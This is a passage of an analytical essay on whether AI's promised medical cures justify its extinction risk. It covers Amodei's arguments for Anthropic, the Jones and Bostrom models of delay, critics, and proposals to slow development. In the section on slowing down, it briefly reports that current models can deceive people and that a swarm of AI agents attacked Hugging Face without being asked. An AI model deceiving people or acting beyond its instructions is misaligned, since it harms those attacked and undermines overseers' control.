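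2. Companies will build it anyway. Amodei wrote in 2024 that its basic development seemed inevitable because powerful market forces drive it. He also fears that authoritarian states will build it first if democracies stop.
3. The size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.
4. A careful company at the front of the field can make its rivals more careful.
5. Such a company should therefore build AI.

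In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks careful training, good safeguards and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks of AI very small. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He also describes how good practice spreads between companies. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few such messages.

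Amodei's urgency is partly personal. He lost his father to hepatitis C a few years before the cure, and he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. His father's death shows that a delay of a few years can be fatal, but it is a weaker reason to accept the risks of powerful AI, because researchers found the hepatitis C cure without endangering everyone else.

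### Which claim the argument depends on

The case for Anthropic depends on the claim that its presence lowers the total risk. If companies were certain to build AI, a careful company that made the whole industry safer would be right to take part even if the benefits were modest. But if market forces will deliver the benefits anyway and Anthropic makes nobody else more careful, it only adds to the race, even if the benefits are vast.

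Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Anthropic therefore reduces the risk of disaster only if its example to other companies lowers that risk by more than the faster race raises it. For instance, if the chance of disaster would be 10% without Anthropic, and its example takes off two percentage points while the faster race adds one, the chance falls to 9%. If the example takes off one point and the race adds two, it rises to 11%. Amodei believes the record supports his strategy, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

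The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks small. He also says that a company racing to set a good example draws others into the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that it could set the example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company can set an example from behind, though less powerfully.

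The benefits matter more to a different decision, which is whether everyone should slow down if they could. Amodei claims both that a delay would cause deaths and that nobody can stop development, but those deaths are a reason against delay only if someone can choose it. If governments can choose a delay, they have to weigh the deaths against the safety gained from the extra time.

### What a year's delay would cost

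About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of those alive. If AI would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year would expose the average living person to a 0.7% chance of a death it would have prevented. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay is worth it for people now living if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

Whether a year of safety work could achieve that depends on how large the risk of extinction is. If the risk is 10%, the year would have to remove only about a fourteenth of it, but if the risk is 1%, it would have to remove more than two thirds. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, without saying how much of that was the chance of extinction. If extinction accounts for a tenth of it, the risk is 2.5%, and a year would have to remove more than a quarter of that risk.

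The threshold falls if AI would save fewer people, if those it saves gain fewer years, or if future people count too.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.7 percentage points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.35 |
| AI would prevent only cancer deaths, about one in six | 0.12 |
| AI would prevent every death, but those saved gain 10 years each, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.18 |
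| AI would prevent every death, and everyone born in the next 800 years counts as much as people now living | 0.05 |

The last row assumes that births continue at today's rate of about 130 million a year. Extinction would prevent all of those births, while a year's delay would hardly affect them. If humanity could last for millions of years and all future people count equally, almost any reduction in extinction risk justifies a year's delay.

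The threshold can stay the same even if the benefits arrive slowly. Suppose AI prevented a tenth of all deaths in its first year, two tenths in its second, and all of them from the tenth year on. A year's delay would then lead to an extra tenth of a year's deaths in each of those ten years, the same 60 million in total. The threshold falls if people can use the delay to prepare. If drug companies validated biomarkers and governments built clinics in the meantime, a year's delay in AI might hold up treatments by only six months, which would halve the threshold to 0.35 points.

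This arithmetic leaves out the illness and poverty that would continue during a delay, as well as disasters short of extinction that caution could help prevent, such as a permanent dictatorship.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-link models, approached the question through income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off. In his model, society should keep running the AI as long as

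value of a year of life < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Here the value of a year of life is a multiple of a person's annual consumption. In the United States, a year of life is valued at about $250,000, or six times the average consumption of about $40,000. Growth divided by risk is ten, so society should continue with AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

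How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. Under a formula in which extra money loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is only five, and society should never start.

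In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. His γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.

| How fast extra money loses value | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite income at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
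| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones considers the top row unappealing, and economists usually assume γ is above 1. In the lower rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because there is a limit to how much people can benefit from wealth. Longer lives justify a far larger gamble, since the gain and the danger are both measured in years of life. In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Amodei also forecasts about a doubling.

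If AI only makes people richer, caring more about the future makes society more cautious. If AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future makes society more willing to take risks. In one example, Jones finds that a 90% risk is worth taking because every later generation would live longer too. But he assumes that a society that rejects AI never lowers its death rate by other means. That is hard to believe over centuries, and without this assumption the case for taking a 90% risk mostly disappears.

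Jones also leaves out safety work, which could make waiting worthwhile. Tom Houlden added it in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, and after correcting an error in August 2025 he found that a pause was the best choice in some cases. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than a certainty that 10% of people will die, though many people would disagree.

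### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the benefits in years of life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die. He asks what would be best for people already living and deliberately leaves out future generations.

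His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The launch raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below

highest risk = 1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left with AI)

Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, only accidents and other rare causes would kill them, and they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. He also calculates the risk limit if AI added only 20 years of life. The table also applies his formula to two cases from Amodei's forecasts.

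| What AI achieves | Years left | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer, adding about three years | 43 | 7% |
| A gain of 20 years | 60 | 33% |
| A lifespan of 150 | about 117 | 66% |
| No more ageing | 1,400 | 97% |

The acceptable risk depends mostly on what AI can do about ageing, and a doubled lifespan has the least evidence of all Amodei's medical forecasts. A gamble can also raise life expectancy without being worth taking. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once.

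In his other models, waiting makes AI safer, so the best date depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. These are some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
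| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, and brief if it succeeds quickly. The longest waits come in between.

These waits are probably too short. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a one in 40 chance of dying each year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The assumption works well enough over several decades, but it exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. With the real death rate of 0.7% in the same formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 12 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter than that, because today's population would grow older and die at a higher rate in the meantime.

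Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a system capable of human-level work, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore often favours hurrying to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before wide release. He warns that governments might exempt the military from a pause, work might move to less careful developers, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

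### Could narrower AI bring the cures?

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues that medicine could get much of AI's benefit from systems built for particular tasks, without general systems that act on their own. AlphaFold is an example of a task-specific system, and people don't generally worry that it will escape its developers' control.

If she is right, each year of delay would lose far fewer than 60 million lives, because only the extra lives that general AI would save should count. If specialised tools could save half of the 60 million, the threshold for a year's delay would fall from 0.7 points to 0.35. Clinical trials would also take equally long whichever kind of system found the drug, so the difference between the two might be small in the first few years.

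Amodei answers that his forecast was never about tools, and AlphaFold is some evidence for his view, since it sped up one step of research far more than the rest. Specialised tools also carry risks, because software that designs useful proteins might help someone design a toxin. But Javorsky only needs to show that such tools would do enough to make waiting for safer general systems worthwhile.

Bostrom's models partly support her. He accepts that a medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence could postpone the best launch date considerably. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would be no worse for them than waiting less than ten years is now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if human-level AI is still decades away.

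### Would patients choose speed?

People who defend rapid AI development often argue on behalf of sick people. But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who studies AI in medicine, has said that patients themselves may prefer to wait.

If people consider only their own survival, seriously ill patients have the most reason to want AI soon. Suppose AI would save everyone at once. To avoid a year's delay, each person should then accept extra extinction risk up to their own chance of dying that year. That is about 0.07 percentage points for a healthy 20-year-old, about 4 for a 78-year-old, and 50 for someone with an even chance of surviving the year. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch.

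But patients also have children and friends. Bostrom concedes that a grandparent may want a slower timetable for a grandchild's sake, though he thinks this roughly cancels out because younger people also want to save their parents. This seems too simple, because someone whose parent dies of cancer loses one person but would lose everyone they love in an extinction. People of any age who care about their families could therefore easily prefer caution.

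The comparison with surgery is also imperfect because a heart patient can refuse the operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. A company that launches a dangerous AI imposes the risk on everyone, including patients who would have refused it. Surveys could show what seriously ill people would choose, but even a large majority in favour could not consent for the rest of the world.

### The promises and the share sale

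In November 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others objected that Amodei's promises of cures served a company that was selling shares. Amodei had made the boldest of these promises in a video for investors.

Amodei had given this danger two years earlier as a reason for Anthropic to say little about AI's benefits, and he returned to the subject often in 2026. He defends Anthropic by saying that it has studied and published the risks of its own products and supported regulation, and that it was accused of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture regulators as a result. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

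Critics have also called Amodei's warnings marketing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the September call to slow down as a ploy before the share sale. Anthropic had by then confidentially filed a draft prospectus, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Calling both his optimism and his alarm marketing does not show which of his claims are false.

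It does give outsiders a reason to discount Anthropic's claims about things only it can see, such as how well its safety work is going. His promise to stop is also harder to rely on after a share sale, because stopping would cost new shareholders much of their money. His best answer has been to offer independent evaluators access to Anthropic like that of its employees, and they had begun work by November.

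### "An extra year or two"

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He thought the pause others called for in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those dangers directly.

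As recently as January 2026, Amodei wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

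Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. By the arithmetic above, a two-year delay would lose at most 120 million lives, and would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1.4 percentage points. So he can ask for a slowdown without giving up any of his claims about the benefits. He doesn't do this calculation or say how much he expects a delay to reduce the risk.

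Amodei and Bostrom both want to wait while safety work is most productive, but they disagree about when that is. Bostrom would usually hurry until human-level AI exists. Amodei wants to slow down before then, because he thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from current models. If he is right, the years before powerful AI are much more useful for safety work than Bostrom assumes.

The proposal also weakens Amodei's earlier claim that development is inevitable. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. The last two steps assume that people can control the pace of development. He still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and governments have given him some reason to. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and China dismissed it as a "Cold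 War playbook".

In the same essay, Amodei still predicts cures for most major diseases in the next five to ten years, as he had in August, before he proposed slowing down. Researchers may be able to do more for medicine with current models than they have so far, which would reduce the effect of a slowdown. But if the cures depend on powerful AI, delaying it by two years should delay them too, unless better preparation makes up the time.

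In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation to limit the speed of AI that improves itself. As a first experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had already compared Amodei's September plan to driving more slowly through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon instead of stopping. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude lie between today's models and a decisive level of capability, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

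Even if each wait delayed every benefit of AI by 14 days, it would need to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. The harm to patients should be smaller than this assumes, since the rule would let biologists use the new model immediately. By Amodei's own reasoning, then, Anthropic could justify waiting much longer.
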